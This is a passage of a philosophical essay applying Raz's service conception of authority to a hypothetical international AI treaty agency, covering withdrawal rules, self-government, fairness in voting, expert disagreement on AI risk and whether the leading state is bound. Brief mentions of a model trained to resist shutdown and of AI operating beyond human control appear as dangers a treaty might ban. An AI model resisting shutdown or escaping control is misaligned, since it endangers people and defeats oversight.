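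On the service conception, an agency has authority over a state for as long as it helps that state act better, whether or not the state is still legally bound by the treaty. If the follower lawfully withdrew from the example treaty while it was working well, the agency might still have moral authority over it, because the follower would still act better by keeping to the common limit. If the leading state began to ignore the limit, the agency might lose its authority over the follower long before the follower's legal duties ended. International law reflects a small part of this idea in Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, under which a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty that international law imposes on it independently of the treaty.

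Withdrawal clauses are still useful, because a government that wants to race can easily persuade itself that the agency no longer serves it. A notice period gives the other members time to examine that claim and to prepare. Suppose the follower would need six months to overtake the leader once it was free to start. If it kept to the limit during the notice period, three months' notice would give the others nine months' warning, and a year's notice would give them eighteen.

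The Montreal Protocol combines binding votes with a slow exit. A two-thirds vote of its members can tighten the controls on chemicals it already covers. Since the 1990 amendment, that vote must include majorities of both the developing and the developed members. The new controls bind every member, including those that voted against them, six months after formal notification. A member can leave, after an initial four years, by giving a year's notice. A member that gave notice on the day it was notified of new controls would still have to obey them for about six months, and would then face the trade rules for non-members. In practice, members have made these changes by consensus, so the protocol is better evidence that states will accept binding votes than that outvoted states will obey them.

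North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how requiring a state to explain its withdrawal can fail to prevent it. Under Article X, a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events to the other members and the Security Council, but the article gives nobody the power to reject its explanation.

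In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting to American and South Korean military exercises and to a demand by international inspectors to visit two sites. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it would complete the withdrawal the following day. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether it validly left. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Security Council imposed sanctions and required it to comply with the treaty's obligations.

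Fear of attack is a serious reason to leave, and North Korea might have been sincere in giving it. But North Korea proposed no other way to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and a wish to avoid inspections is a poor reason to leave a treaty that depends on them. North Korea's people also still received one of the treaty's main benefits, because Japan and South Korea continued to do without nuclear weapons. The service conception could therefore support a continuing duty even if the withdrawal was legally valid. The Security Council could impose sanctions without relying on that duty, since it could respond to the danger whether or not North Korea was still a member.

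The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would halt work towards superintelligence, is meant to prevent a similar escape. A member could leave only because of extraordinary events and with a year's notice. During that year, it would have to help the treaty's technical body make sure that it couldn't build dangerous AI after leaving. The draft would also let members act against any state developing superintelligence, including one that had never joined, with sabotage or military force as a last resort. An agreement among members can't give them the right to attack a state outside the treaty, so they would need another legal ground, such as self-defence or a Security Council decision.

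The exit rule, which requires a state to give up its means of building advanced AI before leaving, makes sense while the treaty works, because a state that left with all its chips could restart the race. The rule is much harder to defend if the treaty has failed. If the leading state were already breaking the limit, the agency would no longer be serving the follower, yet the follower would still have to meet this condition to leave.

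## When should a state decide for itself even if it would decide worse?

Even if a state would act better by obeying the treaty's agency than by deciding alone, the decision might still belong to the state, because Raz's independence condition limits authority to matters on which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. But Raz had individual people in mind, and it isn't obvious that a state ever has a comparable reason to decide for itself when it would decide worse.

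### Learning and choosing

Raz gives two main grounds for letting people decide badly. One is that people become self-reliant by practice. Parents who let a ten-year-old manage her own pocket money expect her to waste some of it, but think the practice is worth more than the money. The other is that some choices, such as whom to marry, are valuable partly because people make them for themselves. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) connects the condition with Raz's idea that autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world". Someone who commits herself to a cause or a career makes it valuable for her in a way it wasn't before, so no expert could have worked out in advance which one was right for her.

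States also learn by practice. A people can hardly get ready for self-government without governing itself, which was a flaw in colonial governments' claim that the peoples they ruled weren't ready. If the AI agency handled every licence application, the follower's officials would never learn to assess a training run, and they couldn't tell if the agency's work got worse. This is a good reason to leave smaller runs to national regulators. It doesn't extend to the most dangerous runs, because the officials' mistakes could kill other people, whereas the child loses only her own money.

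Some national choices also get part of their value from who makes them. New Zealand held two referendums on its flag in 2015 and 2016, and the voters kept the old one. A panel of foreign designers might have picked a better flag, but it would have been less New Zealand's own. The same is probably true of a constitution, or of how schools teach the history of a civil war. But a people isn't quite like a person, because citizens who are outvoted have to live with other people's choice. More than four in ten voters in the final referendum wanted the new flag.

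Besson concludes that deciding certain matters independently is as important for states as for individuals, though for different reasons. She denies that a state's autonomy has the same value as a person's, but points out that states are likely to disagree even more than individuals do, and that there are many good ways to run a country. She warns that "too much international regulation would empty sovereign autonomy of its purpose".

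### Is the condition empty?

None of this settles which matters are the follower's own to decide. Raz admits that the independence condition raises that question without answering it. Critics can therefore call the condition empty, since it seems to mean only that people should decide for themselves whatever they should decide for themselves. In *The Limits of Razian Authority*, Tucker (2012) credits Raz with real limits on what authorities may decide, but thinks he set them out "reluctantly and equivocally".

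Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, raises the further problem that acting well and deciding for oneself may be incommensurable, with no common scale for comparing them. Suppose an international rule on using AI in criminal trials would prevent fifty wrongful convictions a year in a state that adopted it, but the state's parliament wants to design its own courts. It is hard to say how many wrongful convictions the rule would have to prevent to outweigh the loss of that control, or whether any number would.

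The objection that the independence condition is empty is only partly right. A law against unreasonable noise sets no volume limit, but it gives a court a question to answer, and a host can't answer the neighbours' complaint by proving that the music was good. Similarly, under the independence condition, an agency can't claim authority just by proving that it decides better. Some comparisons are also easy to make without a common scale. For example, avoiding a global catastrophe clearly matters more than a state setting its own limit on computing power.

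Still, Raz doesn't supply everything needed to apply the condition to states. His examples suggest asking whether a choice is valuable partly because the people made it themselves. For states, one also has to ask whether a mistake would harm foreigners.

### Deciding well and deciding together

Hershovitz thinks that Raz's main test, the normal justification thesis, leaves out a reason why it matters who decides. In politics, he argues, "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right". Suppose the agency stopped holding votes and let a small committee set the limit in secret, and the limits improved. The normal justification thesis would count this as progress. Hershovitz replies that we care how a government arrives at a law, even though we don't care how a doctor arrives at the right prescription. Officials who decide behind closed doors deny citizens the chance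 to watch and influence the debate, even when they decide well.

The earlier example, in which the agency answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and the state 60, helps show where Hershovitz and Raz disagree. Suppose the agency decides in secret, and open debate and voting would lower its score to 75. The state would still do better by obeying the open agency than by deciding for itself, so the secret and open agencies both pass Raz's normal justification thesis. On Hershovitz's view, the secret agency could still lack authority, and an open agency could have it even with a score of 55, which is below the state's.

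Raz partly accepts this view. He says the value of participation may justify "putting up with some shortfall in other dimensions of performance", and Hershovitz suspects he would accept a larger shortfall than Raz would. But Hershovitz grants that a fair procedure could lose its claim on people if it consistently led to disaster. With dangerous training runs, a single bad decision might be enough for a procedure to lose that claim.

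Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, doubts that democracy could pass a test of results. He reads Raz as requiring that democracy produce sound decisions more often than any other method. That is stricter than Raz's 1986 thesis, which compares an authority only with what its subjects would do without it. Rondel's doubts about voting also apply to an AI agency, because adding voters makes the majority more reliable only if the voters are better than chance. If eleven states vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but this falls to about 25% if each state is right only 40% of the time.

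Rondel also quotes Raz's observation that a voting system counts a vote because someone cast it, whatever their reason. If a chipmaker persuaded five governments to support a higher limit, the agency would count all five votes, even though the chipmaker's profits don't make the runs safer.

### Can fairness be one of the reasons?

Some defenders of democracy think Raz's theory can accommodate democracy. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, considers the view that citizens ought to obey at least some laws because those laws came from a procedure that treated citizens as equals. He and Christiano reply to critics such as Hershovitz that fairness and equality can be among the reasons an authority helps its subjects act on.

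Suppose the agency votes for a limit that is slightly too strict, and the follower's own proposal would have been a little better. If the follower ignores the vote, it gives its own judgement more weight than that of the twenty-nine other parties. If it has a reason to treat them as equals, it may act better overall by keeping to the worse limit. Raz's test is about how well the follower acts, so obeying the agency can pass the test even when the agency's decision is mistaken.

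Hershovitz considered a reply of this kind and rejected it. If the reasons for accepting a fair procedure counted toward meeting the thesis, he argues, the thesis would include every correct theory of legitimacy and so wouldn't be an alternative to any of them. He also thinks the test applies only to the matter a directive regulates, so a rule about prescription drugs has to improve decisions about drugs to pass.

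His point about subject matter is less convincing for a treaty limit than for drugs. A limit on training runs determines how much danger each state may impose on the others and how much each must give up, so fairness is part of what it regulates. The worry about emptiness is stronger, because once fairness counts, nobody can tell whether the agency passes the test without a separate theory of what is fair. Applying the independence condition to states similarly requires a theory of self-government.

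Such a theory is hard to supply for states. Marmor, in *Authority Equality and Democracy*, argues that a practical authority's legitimacy depends partly on fairness, which in politics requires an equal distribution of power. But the example treaty could give equal power to states or to people. Suppose twenty of its members have 5 million inhabitants each and the other ten have 100 million each. With one vote per state, the twenty small members could change the limit against the wishes of the large ones, which have about 91% of the total population. With votes weighted by population, the large members could ignore the small ones. Marmor also argues that debate and decision call for different kinds of equality, so an agency might guarantee every state an equal hearing and still give larger populations more votes.

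Besson thinks democratic coordination is the justification for international law's authority that best respects the equality of individuals and peoples. She also thinks international law isn't yet democratic enough, and points out that people's own democratic laws can contradict the international rules that also apply to them. If the follower's parliament approved a training run after a public debate and the agency then forbade it, citizens could fairly say they had much more influence over parliament's decision than over the agency's.

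But the run could also kill billions of people who have no vote in that parliament. Besson notes that equal political power matters only when people's stakes are interdependent, and here they clearly are. Parliament's vote gives the follower's citizens a voice, but it can't show that the people who bear most of the risk have accepted that risk. An agency that includes other countries gives at least some of those people a voice too.

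### Rules that "we" made

Governments sometimes defend an unpopular law by saying that "we" decided on it together. Hershovitz takes this idea seriously. A football team can decide which tournament to enter, or a couple where to live, and the decision can bind members who wanted something else. He sees no reason in principle why a political community couldn't bind itself in the same way, although he admits it's hard to say whether the losing side has really bound itself.

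Raz discusses the idea that directives bind people because they come from a community they identify with. He accepts that this identification can be valuable, but denies that authority depends on it. On his theory, a newcomer who feels no attachment to a town still has to keep to its speed limits, because her reasons not to run over a child don't depend on feeling at home there. People can also identify passionately with a terrible government. And calling a law "ours" doesn't explain why someone who voted against it should follow the judgement of those who voted for it.

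Cyr (2015) argues in *Functional and Existential Authorities* that this account covers only some authorities. One complaint is that Raz never explains why soldiers should put their country above their own interests. Cyr distinguishes institutions that embody a collective identity from "functional regimes", and thinks people judge the two by different standards. A parliament might be the first kind. An AI agency would almost certainly be a functional regime, since people would want it for its work and few would feel that it expressed who they were.

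Raz's rejection of identification is easier to accept for a body that keeps people safe. Pilots follow air traffic rules over the ocean without belonging to any community that those rules express, and nobody thinks the rules bind them less for that reason. An AI agency that keeps people safe could likewise have authority over countries whose citizens barely know it exists.

The agency's distance from voters is still a disadvantage. A citizen who loses a vote at home may accept a poor law because she shares a country with the winners and might win next time. She is connected to the agency only through the government she helps elect and its single delegate, who may be outvoted for years. According to Kirby, Raz allows that a sense of identification or community can make an authority legitimate when it would otherwise fall just short. A national government might benefit from this, but an agency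 that inspires no loyalty could be justified only by its performance. It would also be poorly suited to settling questions on which people accept defeat mainly because they belong to the same community.

### Training runs, weapons and values

The case for an AI treaty's authority is strongest when the treaty limits training runs that endanger everyone. People may care about choosing their own flag, but few would find it valuable in itself for their country to choose its own limit on computing power. A country that set its limit too high would also put people elsewhere at risk. The treaty's authority would be harder to justify for a run that endangered only the country conducting it, even if the likely number of deaths was the same.

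A limit under an AI treaty still affects a state's self-government, but the treaty's agency could reduce this effect by deciding only what safety requires. The state could then choose which laboratories to support, how to tax them, and how its schools and hospitals should use their models.

Human control of military decisions is harder to classify. The United States and China have agreed in general terms that humans should stay involved in such decisions. An agency with the power to define "involved" would be deciding how countries defend themselves, which is close to the core of self-government. But weapons also kill foreigners, and an automated launch could start a nuclear war by mistake. The case for a rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch is therefore almost as strong as the case for a limit on dangerous training runs. The case is much weaker for a rule that an officer must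 approve every shot from a ship's anti-missile gun, because a missile could sink the ship before the officer responds, and the gun usually fires at missiles, which carry no people.

Requiring human control can also mean accepting worse decisions. Suppose a targeting system mistook civilians for fighters in 2 cases out of 1,000, and trained officers did so in 5. Some people would still want an officer to decide, so that somebody who understands what it means to kill has to answer for each death. On this view, as in Raz's condition, who decides matters as well as the result. But civilians would suffer the extra mistakes, and they might reasonably prefer the machine. Countries could disagree about this in good faith, which is a reason for a treaty to leave them some choice.

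The case for deferring to the agency is weakest on the moral and political values built into AI systems. The agency might, for example, have to decide how models should answer a teenager who asks about contraception or describe a disputed war. Moral experts are hard to identify, as Hershovitz also observes, and countries have less need for a common rule here because one country's models can usually answer differently without endangering anyone abroad. Even if the agency's answers were better than those of the follower state's parliament, it would cut short a debate that a people has reason to conduct for itself.

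A defender of wider treaties could reply that people in the follower state may have little say over these answers anyway. If most of them use models made in the leading state, a foreign company has already chosen how the models talk about contraception and war. A treaty that required developers to let each country adjust the answers would protect self-government rather than restrict it.

That rule would also let a dictator make every model praise him. A government that prevents its people from deciding can't easily appeal to their right to decide. So the defender could argue for a second rule that forbids governments from using models to deceive their citizens or hunt down critics. Besson's account of human rights gives this some support. She thinks international law can legitimately set minimum standards, drawn from the shared practice of democracies, that each state then works out in its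 own way. A treaty of this kind could stop models from inciting genocide and leave the answer about contraception to each country.

Some of the values built into a model also affect people far beyond the country that chooses them. A powerful model trained to resist being shut down could endanger people everywhere. A ban on such training would restrict a model's values, but the case for it would be about as strong as the case for limiting dangerous training runs.

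## Can states know that the treaty serves them, including the most capable state?

An AI agency might be wise and fair without any government being able to tell. Suppose five agencies publish different limits on training runs. One of them has much better judgement than any government, but nobody can find out which. A government choosing at random would follow the good agency only one time in five. On Raz's theory, the good agency has no authority over anyone, because nobody can know that its judgement is better.

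### An authority that nobody can find

For Raz, the purpose of authority is to help people act better by following its directives. They can do so reliably only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what the directives are. People who can't form such beliefs obey the right body only by luck. Kirby quotes Raz's conclusion that "to exist authorities must be knowable".

The condition requires only that a reasonable inquiry would show the authority to be legitimate, not that everyone investigate. Placani notes that for Raz, people should inquire more extensively when they have more to gain from the authority. A swimmer need only glance at a lifeguard's uniform before obeying a shout to get out of the water. A government deciding whether an agency may halt its most advanced AI research should question the agency's staff, study its record and have its own experts check the work.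 So a rich government with several AI laboratories can't escape the agency's authority by saying that it never investigated.

A government with two officials working on AI can't do all this. It could rely on reports from better-equipped governments, since we justify most of our beliefs partly by testimony, as Raz observes in another passage that Kirby quotes. But those reports help only if the governments writing them are independent of the agency.

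Krehoff makes the related argument that international institutions must let the people subject to them form reliable beliefs about the institutions' purposes and capacities, and so should be transparent to all of those people. Krehoff contrasts this with Buchanan and Keohane's view that institutions should be transparent to whoever is best placed to assess them. An AI agency couldn't publish everything, because some of its evidence might help someone build a biological weapon. But people can judge an agency's capacities without seeing that evidence. The agency could publish its experts' financial interests and its past predictions with their results, and show the dangerous details only to cleared inspectors from each member state.

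### Must a government actually believe it?

The follower's president might refuse to read any of this and sincerely think the agency is a fraud. Kirby asks whether Raz also makes the subject's own belief a condition of authority, and finds passages in Raz that support each answer.

Raz says that people who follow an authority remain self-reliant, because their own judgement tells them whom to follow. This is true only of people who believe the authority is legitimate. Someone who obeys from fear of punishment may act just as well, but her judgement hasn't led her to recognise any authority. If belief is necessary, the president's refusal frees the follower from the agency's authority. Yet in an article on political disagreement, Raz says that Nazis and religious extremists are "the people we need a government to control", and he doesn't think their objections cancel the government's authority.

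Kirby thinks Raz has to choose between these positions. Raz suggests as a compromise that people of normal capacities can "in principle" understand why a sound principle is justified, even if they never do. Kirby replies with the example of John Rawls and Robert Nozick, who disagreed deeply about justice. Suppose Nozick was right, and Rawls still couldn't see it after long and careful study. Rawls might have seen it if he had started with different beliefs, but Kirby argues that this means only that he might have seen it if he had been someone else, and that one could say the same of a dog.

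For a treaty, it seems best not to require actual belief. Otherwise a government could free itself by refusing to look at the evidence, and the governments keenest to race would gain most from ignorance. But the state must be able to carry out the inquiry. If the follower's scientists have studied the agency's work with open minds and remain unconvinced, they are in Rawls's position rather than the president's, and the case that the agency has authority over their state is much weaker.

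Kirby also considers a reading on which a government has no authority over people who reject it but may still coerce them. Police could restrain such people but couldn't punish them for breaking a law that never bound them. On this reading, the treaty's other members could protect themselves by stopping chip sales to the unconvinced follower, but they couldn't call this a penalty for disobedience.

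### Placani's doubts

Even a government that is sure the agency passes Raz's tests might not know that the agency has authority. Placani distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it, which means acting as if it were true. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's example, someone believes that a tall ladder is stable but won't act on that belief until she has checked, because so much depends on whether she is right. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis supports only accepting that the agency has authority. If the agency satisfies the thesis, a state would do better by treating it as an authority. That is a reason to act as if the agency had authority, but it isn't evidence that it does.

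This objection depends on whether Raz's theory is correct. If passing the tests is what makes a body legitimate, as Raz usually holds, then evidence that the agency passes them is also evidence that it is legitimate. People who think legitimacy requires something more will find this evidence insufficient, but they disagree with Raz's theory, as Darwall did.

Placani is more convincing about "right reason", Raz's phrase for what people ought to do, all things considered. Raz says little about how to recognise it, so people with different values may judge an authority's success by different tests. Suppose the agency sets a limit that delays new medical models by two years and slightly lowers the risk of catastrophe. One government might consider this the agency's best decision and another its worst, and more data might not settle it. But they could easily agree that the agency had made a mistake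 if it licensed a training run and the resulting model shut down hospitals on three continents.

Placani also reports a worry from the legal philosopher Margaret Martin that Raz expects people to keep assessing whether an authority serves them, yet excludes the reasons they would need to assess it. A treaty could deal with this by separating obedience from review. Governments could obey each of the agency's decisions as it came and review its whole record every two years. Companies similarly accept an auditor's rulings during the year and decide at the annual meeting whether to reappoint the auditor.

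### When nobody's view is good enough

Peter (2020) raises a broader difficulty in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*. Peter distinguishes accounts that base legitimacy on the facts about what ought to be done, on justified beliefs about those facts, or on people's wills. As Scherz explains, Peter takes Raz's account to be about justified beliefs, and objects that on many political questions nobody's belief is justified well enough. The questions are too complex, and people can disagree without anyone having made a mistake or ignored evidence. Peter gives priority to knowledge where we have it, such as the knowledge that decisions promoting slavery or genocide are wrong. Elsewhere, in Peter's view, legitimacy depends on fairly settling conflicts between what different people want.

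Scherz replies that if most political questions are of the uncertain kind, even Peter's account relies mainly on people's equal say. In a later book, Peter argues that legitimacy also depends on how decision-makers respond to evidence. On this view, an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change can't defend itself just by pointing to its voters' support.

An AI agency would face both kinds of question. It could know that nobody should train a model to design pandemic viruses and then give it away, but it could hardly know that the limit on training runs should be 10²⁴ calculations rather than twice that. If Peter is right, the agency needs a fair procedure as well as good science to choose the limit, so voting matters more than it does in Raz's theory.

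### How far apart are the experts?

Experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk from AI. About 100 of them, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, with advisers nominated by 30 countries. The report covers the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it not very likely but serious enough to deserve attention.

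*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

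A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 comes closer to what Raz would call a reasonable inquiry. In it, 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and 80 experts exchanged arguments for months, but few changed their minds. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

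Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress on this question.

A single forecasting question is weak evidence, but it should make governments somewhat less confident in the superforecasters' low estimate of the danger. However, faster progress doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, and it may also produce better safety methods. The experts' wrong forecast is also a reason to doubt an AI agency's judgment, and equally any government's, since both would recruit from the same group of experts.

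### What does the disagreement defeat?

A patient can know that a radiologist reads scans better than she does without knowing what her own scan shows. Similarly, a state could know that the agency judges the danger of AI better than it does without knowing how dangerous AI is. This is harder to know when there are few agreed answers to check the experts' record against. If the agency and the state each do little better than chance, the agency has hardly any claim to authority as an expert. But the state can't claim to be an expert either, so a government that says nobody knows how dangerous large training runs are can't also say it knows its own run is safe.

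The agency could still have authority as a coordinator. Besson cites Jeremy Waldron's idea that a question is of common concern when people do better by accepting a single answer than by each dealing with it as best they can. This can be true even when they disagree about which answer is best. Besson adds that when people reasonably disagree on such a question, having an authority they could coordinate around affects what it is best for each of them to do.

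States would still have to know that a common limit is worth its cost, and this depends partly on the disputed risk. Suppose, in invented units, that a strict treaty costs each state 1 and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost it 200. The treaty is worth having if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 1%. A government that trusts the surveyed researchers' 5% or the AI experts' 3% should want the treaty, and one that trusts the superforecasters' 0.38% should not. (The estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so the comparison is rough.)

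But a government that can't tell which estimate is right can weight each by how likely it is to be right. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that 5% is right, and a four in five chance that 0.38% is, its own estimate should be about 1.3%, which is enough to justify the strict treaty. So when the estimates differ widely, even a government that mostly sides with the optimists can have reason to be cautious.

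The margin is thin, and a somewhat more burdensome treaty would fail the test. A lighter treaty is easier to justify. Suppose inspections and incident reports, without any limit on training runs, would impose a burden of 0.1 and remove a quarter of the danger. They would be worth having if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 0.2%, so all three estimates would support them. They might also produce some of the evidence states need to judge a stricter treaty.

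### A state that judges better than the agency

The leading state may have better experts than the agency. In that case, it would be like Raz's expert pharmacologist, whom the government's drug safety rules may not bind. The agency could then have authority over the follower but not over the leading state.

In the earlier example, the agency answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions about training runs correctly. Suppose the leading state answers 85 correctly. If their errors are independent, the results on average are as follows:

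| | Leading state right | Leading state wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency right** | 68 | 12 |
| **Agency wrong** | 17 | 3 |

The leading state would get five fewer answers right in every hundred if it always obeyed the agency, so its expertise gives the agency no authority over that state. The agency's opinion is still useful, because the leading state is right about 96% of the time when the two agree (68 of 71) but only about 59% of the time when they disagree (17 of 29). A sensible government would therefore check again before starting the run if the agency disagreed, but it would be treating the agency's opinion as advice.

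The leading state could also get 85 questions right overall and still be weak on one kind. Suppose 20 of the questions are about its own runs, from which its laboratories stand to gain, and it answers 12 of these correctly and 73 of the other 80. If the agency is right 80% of the time on both kinds, it gets 16 of those 20 right. The leading state would then get 89 right overall by following the agency on those 20 questions and deciding the other 80 for itself. On Raz's test, the agency would have authority over the leading state's own runs, which are the ones that state most wants to decide about.

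### Could the leading state know that it is better?

A lead of five points is hard to detect. If the leading state and the agency each answered 100 questions, the agency would match or beat the state about one time in five by chance, even if the state is the better judge. They would have to answer about 440 questions to have a 50% chance of showing a difference that passes the usual test of statistical significance. For a state that is right only 60% of the time, about 40 questions would give the same chance of showing that the agency is better.

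Showing who judges better also requires knowing which training runs are safe. If a government cancels a run, nobody learns whether it would have been safe. Developers don't start hundreds of their largest runs, so there are few cases to compare. The leading state could therefore be the better judge for years without anyone being able to show it.

Raz's knowability condition applies to authorities, so the leading state doesn't have to prove that its judgement is better than the agency's to be free of the agency's authority as an expert. If nobody can discover which of them judges better, the agency lacks that authority. But the leading state then has no good answer to people abroad who ask why they should trust its judgement with their lives.

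### The limit that everyone shares

The pharmacologist's exemption is easiest to accept when she is choosing a drug for herself. But suppose the law requires every pharmacy to record its morphine sales so that the police can trace thefts. If she runs a pharmacy, she must keep records too, however much she knows about morphine, because the police need complete records.

A common limit on training runs is more like the morphine record than like advice about which drug is safe. The leading state's engineers may know exactly how dangerous a run would be, but that doesn't reassure rivals who can't check their work. In the earlier model of racing, a state that counts deaths abroad (L = 100) gets −1 when both states hold back and −10 when both race. Suppose the leading state would gain 0.5 by ignoring the agency's limit and avoiding some of the agency's mistakes. If ignoring the limit had more than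 about a 6% chance of setting off a general race, the leading state would do better to obey. Coordination can therefore give the agency authority over a state that judges the danger better than the agency does, at least while that state's rivals keep to the limit.

The leading state can identify some purely technical questions on which obeying the agency doesn't help it, such as how to test its models for hidden faults. Under Raz's domain test, it could treat the agency's instructions on these questions as advice, unless other states relied on the results. It can't do the same with the timing of inspections or the date for ending a pause, because these decisions give states assurance about one another.

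The limit on training runs is harder to classify, because the agency has to both judge the danger and choose one figure for all members. If the leading state could reject the figure whenever its engineers judged the danger differently, the limit would not reassure the other members. It therefore belongs with the questions of mutual assurance. The engineers can still argue their case to the agency before it votes, and the other members have good reason to listen.

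### Exempting the most powerful state

John Tasioulas argues against exempting the United States from international law by appealing to other peoples' self-determination. His argument would apply even if exempting the leading state from an AI treaty never set off a race, because other peoples would still have no say over a danger that its laboratories imposed on them.

However, a treaty can bind every member without giving them all the same duties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of its parties as nuclear-weapon states and forbids the others to acquire nuclear weapons. Tasioulas's argument shows that the leading state can't be above the law, but it doesn't show that the law must treat it like every other state.

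Scherz goes further, arguing that on any one matter an institution has authority over all its member states or over none, though it might have authority over human rights and not over trade. Scherz is mainly concerned with the idea that democracies might owe international institutions less obedience than dictatorships do. If an institution's rules bound only some of its members, no member could rely on them. States of the global North, most of them democracies, also created many of these institutions and still greatly influence them, so rules that bound only the other states would be a form of domination. Scherz's deeper reason is that every state, however well it governs itself, has a duty to respect other people's equal autonomy.

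Scherz accepts that treaties may contain exceptions. The example treaty could set a higher limit for laboratories that accept permanent inspectors, and the same rules would still bind both the leading state and the follower. Other governments can plan for such a clause because they can read it in advance, but they can't plan for an exemption that the leading state grants itself when its engineers feel confident.

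Still, the claim that the agency has authority over all its members or none seems too strong. Suppose the agency orders one member, for no good reason, to give up far more than the rest. On Raz's test, it may lack authority over that member while still serving the other twenty-nine. If Scherz is right, either the order binds the overburdened member anyway or the agency has no authority over any member.

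A narrower rule would fit an AI treaty better. No state may exempt itself from a common limit just because it judges the danger better than the agency does, but a state may object that the limit is unfair or that its rivals have stopped observing it. The leading state has a selfish reason to accept this rule, because the follower is only a few months behind. If better judgement earned an exemption, the follower could claim one as soon as its experts became the best, and the former leader would have to bear whatever risks the follower thought acceptable.
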